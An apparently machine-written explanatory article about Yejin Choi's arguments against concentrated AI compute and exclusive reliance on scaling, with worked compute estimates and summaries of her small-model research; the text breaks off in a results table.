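# Yejin Choi on scale, concentrated computing power and open AI

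## Choi's background and the beginnings of her position, 2021 to 2022

Yejin Choi is a computer scientist who works on natural language processing, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) that deals with human language. She grew up in South Korea, earned her first degree at Seoul National University, wrote software for Microsoft, and then completed a doctorate at Cornell in 2010. By 2021 she was teaching at the University of Washington and leading Mosaic, a project on common sense at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a research institute in Seattle. Common sense here means the background knowledge that people use all the time but rarely state. In October 2022 the MacArthur Foundation awarded her an $800,000 fellowship. The foundation's *Yejin Choi* (2022) is mostly about her attempts to build that knowledge into machines. She later became a senior director at NVIDIA, joined Stanford in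 2025, and in November 2026 launched a company, Noeri, with NVIDIA among its investors.

Outside her field, Choi is now known for an argument about who gets to build AI. She holds that control by a few rich companies is dangerous, that making models larger should not be the only line of research, and that models and data should be open. Only part of this argument appears in what she wrote and said in 2021 and 2022.

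### Models, compute and money

A language model is a program trained on text to predict the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. It is usually then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. The model makes its predictions using a large set of numbers called parameters, which training adjusts to improve the predictions. The number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size. GPT-3, the OpenAI model that most of Choi's remarks in these years were about, has 175 billion parameters.

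Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train or run a model, and also the chips that supply it. Scaling means improving models by adding parameters, data and compute together. By 2021 it had worked well enough that the organisers of ICLR's *Workshop on Enormous Language Models* asked whether it would make models better than humans at every text task or run into limits. Choi gave a keynote at the workshop that May.

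A rule of thumb shows why scaling favours whoever has the most money:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more operations.

Take two imaginary models, which serve as illustrations and describe no real system. The first has 7 billion parameters and trains on 1 trillion tokens:

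6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (1 × 10¹²) = 4.2 × 10²² operations

The second has 700 billion parameters and trains on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁵ operations

The second model is 100 times larger and is trained on 15 times as much text, so it needs 1,500 times the compute. Training compute is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, and a developer who increases one will usually want to increase the other.

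VentureBeat's *The limitations of scaling up AI language models*, a report on a panel at the 2021 NeurIPS conference, describes how Microsoft and Nvidia trained a model of 530 billion parameters on 560 servers with eight chips each. Each chip performed between 113 and 126 trillion operations a second. At 120 trillion, eight of those servers could train the smaller imaginary model in about two months, which a well-funded university group might just manage. All 560 servers could train it in under a day, but they would need more than three and a half years to train the larger one.

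The rule covers only a single training run that works the first time, and leaves out experiments, failed runs and the cost of serving users afterwards. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI left a known error in GPT-3 because it could not justify the cost of retraining the model. The rule also doesn't measure ability. In 2021 DeepMind announced a model that it said could beat others 25 times its size by drawing on an external memory. Still, researchers were already making the basic complaint. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told the NeurIPS panel that most academics lacked the compute to do the science these systems required.

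Open release avoids some of this cost. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run them, so a laboratory can study or adapt the model without paying for the original training. A fully open model also comes with its training data and code. Researchers who have only the parameters can test what a model does, but they cannot check whether the training text contained the answers to a test, or change the data and train the model again. Even with a fully open release, the computing needed to repeat the training from scratch costs just as much, so cost and openness are separate problems.

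### What scaling can teach

Choi's early doubts about scale came from her research on common sense. In a December interview, The New York Times' *An A.I. Pioneer on What We Should Really Fear* (2022), she compared common sense to dark matter because it is everywhere but nobody observes it directly. Everyone knows that a horse has two eyes, so people don't bother to say it. If text leaves out most of what its readers already know, a model that learns only from text is missing some of that knowledge, and more text of the same kind may not supply it. She also told Weinberger (2022), in *The Seattle MacArthur Fellow who teaches common sense to computers*, that a child with no adult to explain simple things, and only YouTube, Reddit and The New York Times to learn from, would not learn successfully.

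Exceptions make the problem harder. A programmer can write down that birds fly and penguins don't, but newborn birds, caged birds and birds covered in oil don't fly either, and people can come up with such cases indefinitely without having been taught them. Choi concluded that hand-written logical rules would never cover enough cases. She wanted to keep neural networks but change what they learned from, so she did not oppose large-scale learning itself.

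Choi's earliest explicit doubt about scaling that can be dated is from May 2021. In *Commonsense AI*, the slides for a keynote at the machine learning conference ICLR, Choi (2021) asked whether the path to common sense was to "brute force larger networks with deeper layers", and answered that nobody gets to the moon by making the world's tallest building taller. She may well have said something similar before. An earlier article, MIT Technology Review's *AI still doesn’t have the common sense to understand human language*, reports her hope that a harder test of common sense would get researchers to look beyond deep learning, the family of many-layered networks that includes all these models. But that is a criticism of the method, and it applies to small models as much as to large ones.

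In the keynote, Choi backed the moon remark with an experiment. She and her colleagues had built ATOMIC, a collection of 1.33 million everyday inferences in plain language, such as that someone who gets a car repaired probably wanted to maintain it and will now have to pay the bill. They used it to train COMET, a model of about 400 million parameters that produces such inferences for new situations. Human judges rated 84.5% of COMET's inferences correct, compared with 73.0% for GPT-3, which is more than 400 times larger, and 36.6% for its predecessor, GPT-2.

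COMET had been trained on a vast number of examples of this task, while GPT-3 was given only a few in its prompt. The result is therefore good evidence that the right data can make up for a very large difference in size on a narrow task, but much weaker evidence that scaling stops improving results. A believer in scaling could cite the same chart, because GPT-3 scored twice as high as GPT-2, although GPT-3's worked examples may account for some of that increase.

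Her other approach was to change how a finished model produces text. One method, NeuroLogic, forces a model's output to satisfy logical conditions, such as using every word on a list. Smaller models using it without training on the task outperformed larger models that had been trained on it. A second method, DeLorean, lets a model that normally writes from left to right take account of a story's ending before filling in its middle. Its gains in coherence look modest. Judges scored its results at 2.97, compared with 2.86 for a competitor trained on the task, and well below the 7.83 for people.

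By spring 2022 Choi's doubts about scale extended to values. In *The Curious Case of Commonsense Intelligence*, an essay for the journal *Daedalus*, Choi (2022) credited large-scale data and compute with opening "entirely new opportunities" and praised the coherence of GPT-3's paragraphs. She also described Delphi, an experimental model that her group had trained on 1.7 million examples of people's ethical judgments on everyday situations. Human checkers agreed with Delphi between 80 and 92 percent of the time, and with untuned GPT-3 52.3 percent of the time. From this she inferred that "massive scale alone" does not give a model human values. That claim is limited to scale without task-specific training. As with COMET, a model trained for the task beat one that was not, and the comparison does not show how a larger model would do with the same training. The essay also describes her group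 using commonsense knowledge drawn from GPT-3 to teach other models, so her alternative to the giant models already relied on one.

In December 2022, the computer scientist Jeff Clune challenged Choi directly at a public debate on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. According to *Machines that think like humans*, a report of the event, he asked why anyone should abandon scaling when each GPT model had fewer flaws than the one before. Choi replied that ChatGPT, then a few weeks old, was no larger than the biggest GPT-3, and that its training had improved through a great deal of human feedback. Her reply answers part of Clune's question, since size could not explain ChatGPT's improvement, but it does not account for the earlier improvements from GPT-1 to GPT-3, when the models grew enormously.

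In the interview with The New York Times, Choi called herself "a big fan of GPT-3", but objected that admirers picked out its best answers and that doing so took human intelligence. She thought average performance was the fairer test, and on that test she saw no reason to believe that general intelligence was near.

### Cost, access and control

None of these arguments concerns who owns the models. The claim that scaling cannot teach common sense applies no matter who does the scaling, and someone who rejects it may still object that only a few companies can pay for scaling. Choi later held both views, so the second can easily be read into her early work.

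There is no record of Choi objecting to concentrated control in 2021, but written evidence from that year is thin. In September she gave an interview to the AI podcast TWIML. The published notes, *Social Commonsense Reasoning with Yejin Choi* (2021), list common sense, storytelling and the future of her research as topics. They don't mention cost or access, but one paragraph of notes is poor evidence of what was left out of a long conversation. Most of her talks that year are known only from titles or slides.

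Choi had encountered the issue by October 2021, when she sat on a panel with Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Miles Brundage of OpenAI and Percy Liang of Stanford. Microsoft Research's announcement of the panel, *Large-scale neural platform models* (2021), listed among the field's concerns a split between haves and have-nots in which only a few industrial organisations could build large-scale models. It is unknown whether Choi responded to this point or what she said if she did.

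Choi's talk titles are the most likely source of confusion, because she has used the image of David and Goliath to make two different points. Her own list of talks includes "David V.S. Goliath in the Era of Gigantic Neural Networks" in May 2021 and a talk with a similar title at Stanford that August. In recent years she has used the image for concentrated power. In *Catalyzing Discovery*, a Stanford profile written after September 2025, Morrison reports her describing a Goliath that only a handful of companies can build and asking drily what could go wrong. In the early talks, she used it for a contest that smaller models could win. When she gave the talk again at the Interspeech conference in September 2022, Choi (2022) conceded in the abstract of *David V.S. Goliath* that scale "appears to be the winning recipe" on leaderboards, the public rankings of models by test score. She then promised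 to show that smaller academic models could still have an edge over "industry-scale" ones if they had better knowledge or algorithms. She took for granted in the abstract that industry had the giant models and academia did not, but she didn't call this unjust or dangerous there.

The other texts of 2022 touch on related issues but do not address the subject directly. The *Daedalus* essay does not discuss cost, access or control. Choi told Weinberger that there should be more policy and regulation on how AI is developed and used, but this would apply to small developers as much as large ones. At the December debate she repeated a rumour that OpenAI had spent more than $10 million on human annotation for ChatGPT. She meant it as a technical point, that people's labour rather than size had made the difference. The figure also suggests that better training can cost as much as a small laboratory's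 whole budget, but the report of the debate does not record her drawing that conclusion.

Choi came closest to her later position in the New York Times interview. David Marchese asked whether AI might one day make ethical decisions against its designers' wishes, or whether some person or private interest would always influence those decisions. Choi said the first was the aspiration and the second "what actually inevitably happens". She gave the example of Delphi, her own laboratory's model, which she said leaned left because many of the workers who labelled its data did. She wanted AI that reflects the range of people's values. This concern about whose judgments end up in a model may have contributed to that later position, but she did not connect it to the price of compute or to the number of companies that could pay it.

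Choi's earliest clear statement of the connection on record is in her TED talk of April 2023, nearly two years after the remark about the moon.

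## Her case against AI controlled by a few companies

Choi gave the talk in Vancouver, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4. According to Cool Hunting, she followed Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who had demonstrated new uses for ChatGPT. Axios' *The global elite is excited and terrified by AI* (2023) reports that most of the audience raised their hands to say that AI excited them, and most raised them again to say that it scared them. Another speaker, Eliezer Yudkowsky, wanted AI development shut down because machines more intelligent than people might kill everyone. Alexandr Wang, who ran Scale AI, wanted the United States and its allies to put AI to military use faster than their adversaries.

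In *Why AI Is Incredibly Smart and Shockingly Stupid*, Choi mostly discussed common sense and made her case about ownership in a few sentences. She argued that training the largest models costs so much that only a few technology companies can afford it, so power is already concentrating in those companies. Because researchers elsewhere lack the means to "inspect and dissect" the models, everyone else is "at the mercy of those few tech companies", which she considered even worse for safety. She also objected to the models' carbon footprint, but that objection is about size rather than ownership, since ten companies that each train a giant model will use more energy than one.

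Chris Anderson, the head of TED, then asked whether she could be sure scaling would fall short when each new model brought such a leap. Choi agreed that scaling had improved performance across the board, but said nobody knew whether it could supply what was still missing. She asked whether people would like having "extreme-scale AI models that only a few can create and own" even if scaling could do that.

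In her reply, Choi separated the issue of who owns AI from the dispute about scaling. If scaling works, the objection to ownership by a few companies becomes more serious, because they will control something more powerful. But Choi put the objection as a question, and she said little in the talk about what the owners might do wrong. She gave fuller reasons in 2025 and 2026.

### Who can afford to build

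Her argument starts with cost, where the evidence is good, though much of it is old. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* describes how companies overtook universities in AI research.

| Industry's share | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs hired | 21% (2004) | nearly 70% (2020) |
| Papers at ten leading conferences with an industry co-author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
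| Largest AI models | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Top results on 20 benchmarks, alone or with universities | 26% (2013) | 90% (2022) |

In 2021, industry's image-recognition models were on average 29 times larger than universities'. Academic demand for machine-learning chips at Canada's national computing service rose 25-fold after 2013, and in recent years the service could meet only 20 percent of it. The planned National AI Research Resource, which would give American academics publicly funded computing and data, was to have $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year, while Google spent roughly $1.5 billion in 2019 on its DeepMind laboratory alone.

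These figures compare two sectors, while Choi's claim is about a handful of firms. Industry's share of the largest models would still be 96 percent if 200 companies had built them. The stronger reason to expect only a few builders is that a single large training run costs too much for most companies and every university. The figures also stop around 2022, and the gap has probably widened since, because the largest training runs have grown much faster than public computing budgets.

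### What outsiders can inspect

Choi complains that closed models are hard to inspect. Anyone with an account can question one and study its answers, but to explain them a researcher may need the model's parameters, its training data and a record of how the developer trained it. Companies keep most of this private.

Testing from outside can still reveal a good deal. Brookings gives the example of Joy Buolamwini, an academic, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, who showed in 2018 that commercial facial-recognition systems had gender and racial biases. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), whose last-named author is Choi, compared the answers of more than 70 open and closed language models and found them strikingly alike. But the researchers could not establish the cause from outside, partly because developers had not disclosed how they trained the models.

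Governments have had more access than most academics. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the American AI safety institute test their models before release, and the institute and its British counterpart jointly tested a model from each company. The agreements were voluntary, so the testers depended on the companies' cooperation.

Disclosure laws rely less on companies' goodwill. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The larger imaginary model from the earlier calculation would reach about 63 percent of that threshold. The largest developers of models above the threshold must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and must report critical safety incidents to the state. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish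 a summary of their training material, and lets the European Commission evaluate the models itself.

Choi's description is therefore less accurate than it was in 2023, when outsiders had almost no right to any of this. But a developer's summary doesn't let researchers examine the model itself, and independent scientists still need the owner's permission to look inside a closed model.

### The Security Council briefing

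Choi made this argument to the United Nations Security Council on 24 September 2025, a month when South Korea, where she grew up, held the presidency. Her briefing, *A Call for Expanding the AI Frontier for All* (Choi, 2025), began with what AI was doing for medicine and the natural sciences. She then said that energy and investment had converged on one approach to progress, scaling, which had produced impressive results but left the most advanced models to "a mere handful of companies in just a few countries".

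She mainly argued that this concentration narrows both the science and the group of people who shape it. Most of the world cannot afford to experiment at the frontier, so the field loses the perspectives of researchers, institutions and whole societies that might have led to discoveries or changes of direction. In her view, breakthroughs rarely happen when everyone takes the same approach.

Research cited by Brookings offers some support for this, suggesting that AI specialists in companies favour methods that need a lot of data and compute, and give less attention to ethics and to fields such as health care. Yet researchers at Google invented the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT, in 2017, so a few rich companies can evidently make basic discoveries. It is hard to test whether a more dispersed field would have made more discoveries, or different ones.

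Choi wanted to widen the frontier by building smaller models that learn from less data and AI that serves all communities. She said leading models do worse in many languages other than English and reflect narrow cultural assumptions, which shuts entire communities out of the benefits. To fix this, she thought developers would have to rethink the training data, what the models learn to do and how to evaluate them, rather than patch gaps afterwards. She admitted that basic questions remained unanswered, including what meaningful fluency is for an AI system and how to measure whether its values fit different societies.

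It is less clear that concentration causes this problem. The web has far more English than any other language, so a small developer that trains on it would have the same imbalance in its data. Choi conceded in January 2026, in The TWIML AI Podcast's *The Evolution of Reasoning in Small Language Models with Yejin Choi*, that the Internet does not reflect humanity evenly and that the leading companies' models generally handle differences in values better than open-source ones. She said open-source developers have put less effort into data and safeguards, and took this as a reason for academics to do more work on open models.

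Concentration matters more when a community wants to fix the problem. If a large company sees no profit in serving speakers of a small language, those speakers can do little about it unless they or an ally can build or adapt a model.

Choi ended with three requests:

- Governments and international bodies should fund risky research with large potential rewards, because markets favour short-term, profitable work.
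- They should build shared public infrastructure. This would include open datasets in many languages and media, tests of cultural pluralism and practical usefulness, and compute for universities and countries that otherwise have none.
- They should train more people, through fellowships, exchanges between countries, advanced courses and lasting joint institutes.

She did not give a budget or say who would run the infrastructure. None of these measures would restrict the companies. Shared compute would let more people do research, but the companies would still own the most capable models.

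Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, addressed the same session. According to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’*, he said that AI could surpass people at most cognitive tasks within five to ten years, and that scientists still did not know how to design systems that would reliably follow instructions and not harm anyone. He warned of loss of human control and of malicious use in bioweapons, cyberattacks and disinformation. Like Choi, he was also concerned about the concentration of economic, political or military power. But he asked for much more research on safe AI and for substantial government oversight and control, whereas Choi asked mainly for more people to be able to take part.

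Several governments took up her theme. Algeria's foreign minister said that Africa had 18 percent of the world's people and 1 percent of its capacity to store and process data. Sierra Leone's foreign minister wanted a global framework to limit the harm from a few countries and private companies holding such power. Mishra reports in *AI must not decide humanity’s fate, UN chief warns Security Council* that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, made the gap in AI capacity between rich and poor nations one of his four priorities.

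The United States rejected any attempt by international bodies "to assert centralized control" over AI. Its representative argued that broad overregulation itself encourages centralization, and called "ideological fixations on social equity" a danger to progress. Choi had not proposed a central regulator, so this did not answer her directly. But the US position makes her plan harder to carry out, because shared international infrastructure would be much weaker without the country where many of the leading companies are based.

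### Profit and the public interest

In the January 2026 interview, Choi told The TWIML AI Podcast that many people at the few companies controlling AI mean well, but that competition for profit and attention can push their products away from what is good for humanity. For example, an AI system that selects what people see to hold their attention may make them more hostile to each other. Researchers could instead design AI to help people understand opposing views and work through disagreements democratically. She doubted that this would happen unless someone set out to do it, and wanted nonprofit organisations to help design the future of AI.

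She summed up her aim as "AI of humans, for humans and by humans". "Of humans" meant that AI should draw its knowledge, values and norms from all of humanity. "For humans" meant that it should serve everyone, not only people working for some companies in some countries. She feared that careless design could lead to AI that serves AI, or even to humans working for AI.

This argument is about profit, and having fewer companies does not necessarily increase the harm. Twenty companies competing for the same users may have stronger reasons to exploit people's attention than one company with a secure monopoly. Choi herself attributed the danger to competition. Adding commercial rivals would not solve the problem she described, although adding universities and nonprofits might. She offered no measurements, but the incentive is plausible for any product that earns more the longer people use it.

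### Different developers, similar answers

*Artificial Hivemind* bears on another of Choi's fears, that AI will make human expression more uniform. Jiang and colleagues collected 26,070 requests from real conversations between people and chatbots. The requests have no single right answer, such as a request for a metaphor about time. Their main experiment used 100 of them. The paper gives detailed results for 25 models, each of which answered each of these 100 requests 50 times, for a total of 125,000 answers. The settings allowed a good deal of randomness.

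To compare answers, the researchers used a program that turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. The similarity of two answers with vectors *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. Answers to different requests typically scored between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79 percent of cases, a model's 50 answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

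The finding supports Choi's worry but weakens the case for her remedy. If most people write with the help of a few similar models, their writing may well converge. But the similarity held across companies and countries, and between open and closed models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, had a similarity score of 0.81 with OpenAI's closed GPT-4o and 0.82 with one of Alibaba's models. Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers may share data sources or train on text that other models wrote. If so, having more developers use the same material would add little variety.

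The size of the effect is in dispute. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found almost the same average similarity within each model, 0.805, using 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. They object to the comparison with answers to unrelated requests, because those would differ in topic and vocabulary anyway. They instead compare answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of them exceeded 0.8. In *Artificial Hivemind*, 61.2 percent of all pairs exceeded 0.8 under a setting meant to increase variety. Some convergence therefore remains, but much of the high score comes from answering the same question.

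Neither team has a usable human baseline. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a model that often does so may be copying them. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid participants but did not use the results, because they suspected a language model had written most of the answers.

They also re-analyzed 2,150 metaphors for time from 43 open-weight models in the original study and found a river in 90.2 percent of them, compared with 80.5 percent in their own newer set. The prompts and the ages of the models differed, so this comparison does not show that open-weight models are less varied, but it gives no sign that open release alone produces variety.

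Researchers also disagree about the remedy, which matters for control. Jiang and colleagues think changes to training should be part of the solution, so that users do not have to arrange variety for themselves, but only someone able to train a model can make those changes. Schaeffer and colleagues found that rewording the request, such as by asking the model to avoid the most predictable metaphor, made answers more varied on most measures. Among answers they could classify, the most common idea's share fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent. The number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, so users seem able to reduce the convergence but not remove it.

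*Artificial Hivemind* also includes 31,250 human judgments, with 25 people assessing each item. Reward models, the programs that score answers during training, matched people's average ratings less well when answers were about equally good or when people disagreed. Training on such scores could favour one answer where people would accept several. All the requests were in English, so the study cannot test what Choi told the Security Council about other languages. It also did not measure any effect on how people think.

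Choi's case still centres on a fear of uniformity. In November 2026 she and Carlos Guestrin argued in Noeri's *The plural of intelligence* against a future in which a few people own one superintelligence and everyone else inherits its blind spots. DeepSeek's answers resemble OpenAI's, which suggests that models with separate owners can share blind spots. Variety would depend on different data and training methods as well as separate owners.

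### Whether a few developers are easier to oversee

Some people who share Bengio's concerns might see an advantage in concentration. A government can inspect five companies more easily than 500, and five can more easily agree to slow down. The owner of a closed model can also correct a fault for all its users at once, which is impossible after people have downloaded the parameters. California's law relies on a similar concentration, since its threshold of 10²⁶ operations covers only developers that can pay for enormous training runs.

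But inspectors also need expertise, and concentration tends to leave them with less of it. If industry hires most new AI PhDs, fewer independent specialists remain to check companies' claims. Brookings adds that academics without access to industry's models or the resources to build competing ones will struggle to explain how those models go wrong. A government that depends on the same few companies for its own AI may also hesitate to punish them. Having few developers makes oversight easier only if the overseer has legal powers, access to the models and independent experts.

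Choi's requests to the Security Council would help with the last of these. University-scale compute is far too small to create new rivals to the largest companies, but universities can use it to train people to test those companies' models and to keep some of those people outside industry. A government could fund that and still supervise the largest developers as closely as Bengio wants.

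## Her case that larger models are not the only path

In her 2023 TED talk, Choi said people often asked her whether meaningful research was still feasible without the largest companies' computing power. She believed it was, and in much of her technical work since 2021 she has tried to make smaller models more capable.

### What she claims about scale

In the talk, Choi accepted that the largest models keep acquiring more commonsense knowledge, though vivid images such as the tall building that never reaches the moon make her claim easy to overstate. When Chris Anderson asked whether her work could combine with OpenAI's, she suggested that there might be a "Goldilocks Zone", a right amount of scale beyond which something else would work better. She did not think smaller was always better either. She didn't say where the zone might lie, which makes the idea hard to test, because a supporter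 can place the limit a little higher whenever a larger model does better.

By January 2026 she was objecting mainly to companies following one another into scaling. She told The TWIML AI Podcast that they do this because scaling is a proven way to make models more capable, and therefore a safe choice. She was not against the effort and was curious to see how far it would go, but she worried about everybody trying the same thing, as she had told the Security Council. She thought even a fraction of the same investment would get much more out of small language models, meaning models that a university or small firm can afford to train or adapt. The size that counts as small keeps rising, and in the interview she called 32 billion parameters slightly more than medium.

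Choi expected AI to follow computers and phones, which started out large and became smaller and more powerful. The comparison only partly supports her case, because small computers reached almost everyone but the largest data centres also kept growing, and few organisations can afford one.

Her more ambitious aim is to find a way for machines to learn from far less data. People do this with a brain that, she noted, uses less energy than a light bulb. She did not know whether anyone would find such a method. Current models, in her account, are only as good as their data, so developers have to train a model on everything it might have to handle. Her own recent methods work within that limit, which she admitted she found a little disappointing.

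In 2023, Choi showed errors that GPT-4 had made on simple puzzles. When she asked how long 30 garments would take to dry in the sun if five took five hours, its answer was 30 hours. It also gave a long and useless procedure for measuring six litres with a six-litre jug. Choi called such mistakes "an unavoidable side effect" of brute-force scale. Later models can handle puzzles like these, so the mistakes were avoidable. But scale alone may not have removed them, because developers also improved the data and the post-training, which follows next-word prediction and uses chosen examples, human judgments or rewards.

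Three methods better illustrate what Choi has in mind. She is the last-named author of the paper on each, a position that usually goes to a senior researcher.

### Filtering what a large model writes

Distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. In *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation* (2021), West, Bhagavatula and colleagues used it to turn GPT-3's general ability into a small model specialised in common sense:

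1. The largest version of GPT-3 wrote 165,000 everyday events, such as someone looking at flowers.
2. Curie, a smaller and cheaper version, wrote ten inferences for each event under each of seven headings, such as what the person needed beforehand. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 6.46 million statements.
3. People judged 10,000 of these statements, and a small program called a critic learned from their judgments to predict which statements people would accept.
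4. The researchers discarded the statements that the critic rated worst. At the strictest setting 2.5 million remained, and the share that people accepted rose from 78.5 to 96.4 percent.
5. They trained GPT-2 XL, an older model about a hundredth the size of the largest GPT-3, on the remaining statements.

They then asked people to judge each model's inferences about new events.

| Model | Inferences accepted |
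|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL without this training | 45.1% |
| GPT-3 | 73.3% |
| GPT-2 XL trained on all the generated statements | 78.4% |
| GPT-2 XL trained on statements written by people | 81.5% |
| GPT-2 XL trained on the most strictly filtered statements | 87.5% |

Much of the difference came from the critic, which removed more than 60 percent of the training data and improved the student by nine points. The method was also cheap. West and colleagues estimated that the 6.46 million statements cost about $6,000, while about 600,000 human-written ones would have cost about $40,000.

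As in Choi's earlier COMET experiment, the small model did better on the one task it had been trained for. The difference in size may also be smaller than it looks. West and colleagues tested GPT-3 with the same procedure that had produced the statements, which suggests that the answers came from Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3. They had used Curie because 12 million generations from the largest version would have cost too much.

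The student also depended on a company's model, and the researchers had OpenAI's permission to release GPT-3's output. They tried two much smaller models with public parameters, GPT-J and a version of T5. People accepted about 72 percent of these models' unfiltered statements, compared with 78.5 percent of GPT-3's. A group without access to GPT-3 could therefore have started with somewhat worse statements and relied more on the critic.

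### Choosing more varied problems

Synthetic data are training examples that a model writes. They tend to be repetitive, as one would expect from *Artificial Hivemind*, so generating ten times as many may not teach a model much more. In *Prismatic Synthesis*, Jung, Han and colleagues (2025) looked for a measure of the data's variety that would predict how much a model learns.

They used gradients. For a mathematics problem *x* with solution *y*, the gradient describes how each parameter would have to change to make the model more likely to write *y* when given *x*. Two problems about trains and apples may have nearly the same gradient if they need the same reasoning. A small model, the proxy, calculates the gradients. Jung and colleagues used a proxy with 0.5 billion parameters, although Choi mentioned 1.5 billion in the interview. They then measured the variety of a whole dataset:

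variety = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

Each λᵢ is the share of the gradients' variation that lies along one independent direction, and the shares add up to 1. The score is roughly the number of different lessons in the data. It is 1 if all the examples would change the model in the same way, and 1,000 if 1,000 examples would all change it in unrelated ways.

To test the measure, Jung and colleagues built 300 datasets from synthetic examples and trained a model on each. Among datasets of 100,000 examples, the more varied ones generally produced models that scored higher on unfamiliar tests, with a rank correlation of about 0.9. A varied set of 10,000 often beat a more repetitive set of 100,000. But on tests that resembled the training problems, the number of examples mattered more.

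The method produces new data in a repeating cycle. A 72-billion-parameter model writes problems after seeing five examples, and a 32-billion-parameter teacher solves them. The proxy calculates a gradient for each problem and solution, and a standard program groups similar gradients into clusters. The researchers keep only new examples that fall into the emptier clusters, and use some of them as the examples for the next round. The teacher solves each problem three times, and the problem stays if at least two answers agree, without anyone checking the answers.

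Once they had a million examples, they trained PrismMath-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and compared it with models of the same size that had learned from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model with 671 billion parameters.

| Student | Solutions written by | Examples | Average on seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrismMath-7B | 32-billion-parameter teacher | 1.0 million | 75.25 |
| R1-Distill-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 800,000 | 72.80 |
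| OpenThinker2-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 1.14 million | 72.36 |

The figure of 800,000 comes from DeepSeek's own description of its model, as reported in *LLM Encoder vs. Decoder* (2025).

PrismMath-7B beat R1-Distill-7B on six of the seven tests, but about a third of its lead came from a test of simple word problems. PrismMath-7B scored 95.95 on that test, but the researchers had built it from a model that already scored 96.11, so the new data cannot explain that part of the lead. On the other six tests, the lead averages 1.9 points. DeepSeek also meant R1-Distill-7B for general use, and some of its training examples taught skills that mathematics tests don't measure.

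The result is still impressive for a weaker teacher. But it comes from comparing a small teacher's varied problems with other people's datasets from a large teacher. To isolate the effect of the teacher, researchers would have to give DeepSeek-R1 the same varied problems and filter. It might then easily beat the smaller teacher.

### How much the smaller teacher saves

Choi told The TWIML AI Podcast that the alternative teacher was 20 times larger. That is correct for the number of parameters, but DeepSeek-R1 does not use them all at once. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describes building it on DeepSeek-V3-Base. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), that design activates only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, so the two teachers need:

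DeepSeek-R1: 2 × (37 × 10⁹) = 7.4 × 10¹⁰ operations per token

32-billion teacher: 2 × (32 × 10⁹) = 6.4 × 10¹⁰ operations per token

For solutions of the same length, the smaller teacher uses only about 14 percent less computation than DeepSeek-R1, and solving each problem three times outweighs that saving. Choi said her team threw away the vast majority of what it generated, so a million finished examples may well have taken more computation than DeepSeek-R1 would have needed to solve a million problems once.

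The smaller teacher needs far less memory. A computer running DeepSeek-R1 has to hold all 671 billion parameters in memory, which takes 671 gigabytes at one byte each. The smaller model takes 32 gigabytes, so it fits on one high-end chip, which matters a great deal to a university laboratory. Even so, Jung and colleagues used up to 16 servers of Nvidia's H100 chips to speed up the work, twice as many as the hypothetical well-funded university group described earlier would have.

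The small teacher also got its ability from the large one. *AraReasoner* (2025) explains that DeepSeek distilled its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek-R1. Jung and colleagues also started their cycle with 94,000 problems whose solutions DeepSeek-R1 had written. They didn't have to pay to build a large model because DeepSeek already had. The final training of DeepSeek-V3 alone took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about $5.6 million at $2 an hour.

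Both distillation methods therefore support a limited version of Choi's claim, that once someone has built a large model, others can use it to make good small ones. Neither method shows that the field would have got as far without large models.

### Rewarding useful thoughts

RLP, short for reinforcement learning pre-training, needs no larger teacher. Normally a model predicts the next token directly from the text before it. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, made the model write out a thought first, and rewarded the thought according to how much it improved the prediction:

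reward = log p(next token | earlier text, thought) − log p̄(next token | earlier text)

Here p is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token after writing the thought, and p̄ is the probability from a slowly updated average of the model's recent versions, which predicts without any thought. If a thought raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.5, the reward is log(0.5 / 0.2), or about 0.92. If it lowers the probability from 0.2 to 0.1, the reward is about −0.69.

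The document supplies the correct token, so nobody has to write or check answers, and the method works on ordinary web pages. In the main experiments, the model writes 16 thoughts, each up to 2,048 tokens long, at one random position in each document. Training then makes the thoughts with above-average rewards more likely.

All this writing takes a lot of computation. With a model of 1.7 billion parameters, Hatamizadeh and colleagues calculated that RLP on 170 million tokens used as much compute as ordinary training on 6 billion, about 35 times as much text. They compared the results on mathematics and science tests:

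| Further training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 34.19 |
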